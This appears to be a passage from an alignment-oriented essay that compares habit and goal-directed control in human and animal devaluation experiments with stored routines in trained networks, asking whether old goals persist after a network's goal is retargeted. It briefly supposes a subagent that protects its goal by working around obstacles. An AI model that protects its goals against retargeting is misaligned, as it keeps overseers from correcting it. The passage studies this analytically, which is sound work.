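Habitual goals make this check less reliable. Suppose someone has given up coffee but habitually sets out to get one at eleven o'clock. If the office machine is broken, they may plan a trip to a café. This behaviour is flexible and serves the old goal, but all the flexibility comes from the planner, and the habit only supplies the goal. If the person is in a meeting without coffee at eleven, the goal may not come up that day. A subagent that protected the goal would try to get around the meeting, for example by finding a reason to leave.

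### From brains to networks

Habits and a network's stored routines can both depend on values or responses that past experience has fixed, with no link to the place that represents the current goal. Changing the goal leaves these values and responses as they are until new experience changes them. The devaluation experiments are a reason to expect old behavior to persist after a goal change in any system that stores what it learns this way, but they can't show how much of a particular network works like this.

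Devaluation also changes less than retargeting would. The students who learned that gold now cost them money still wanted money, and only the best way to earn it had changed. An action that fails to adjust to this smaller change is unlikely to adjust to a new top-level target. But an action that does adjust to it may not adjust to a new target. People's success in dropping gold shows that their planning can use new information about a goal they already have, which is less than Wentworth's prediction requires.

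The amount of practice also differs greatly. The longest training in de Wit's experiments averaged about 11,000 presses, while one of the Sokoban networks trained for 250 million moves. A network's routines might therefore be much more firmly established than any these experiments produced. But its practice may also be far more varied than pressing one key for one snack, which would favour general methods.

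A brain also keeps learning as it acts. If a habit leads to bad results, its stored value can fall, as in the calculation with the poisoned food. A network's weights usually stay fixed after training, so an outdated routine could return in every new task until someone trained or edited it away. The model could write itself a warning, but this would help only while the warning stayed in its context, and only if its reasoning could overrule the routine.

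Extra time helped people replace an old response with a new one, and a model that writes out its reasoning can also take longer over a decision. The extra time would help with a routine whose output the main search checks before acting, but would do little for a routine that bypasses the search, such as the one that kept placing line breaks in the same spots when researchers changed the numbers in a language model's workspace.

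In other ways, networks are easier to study. Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, look for signs of the two kinds of control in brain scans. Engineers, by contrast, can record every activation in a network and change any of them. They can also freeze the weights, which rules out new learning during a test more completely than withholding pellets does. They can make the same edit to copies of one network saved at different stages of training. If later copies adjusted less to the new goal, that would directly parallel the effect of overtraining in rats.
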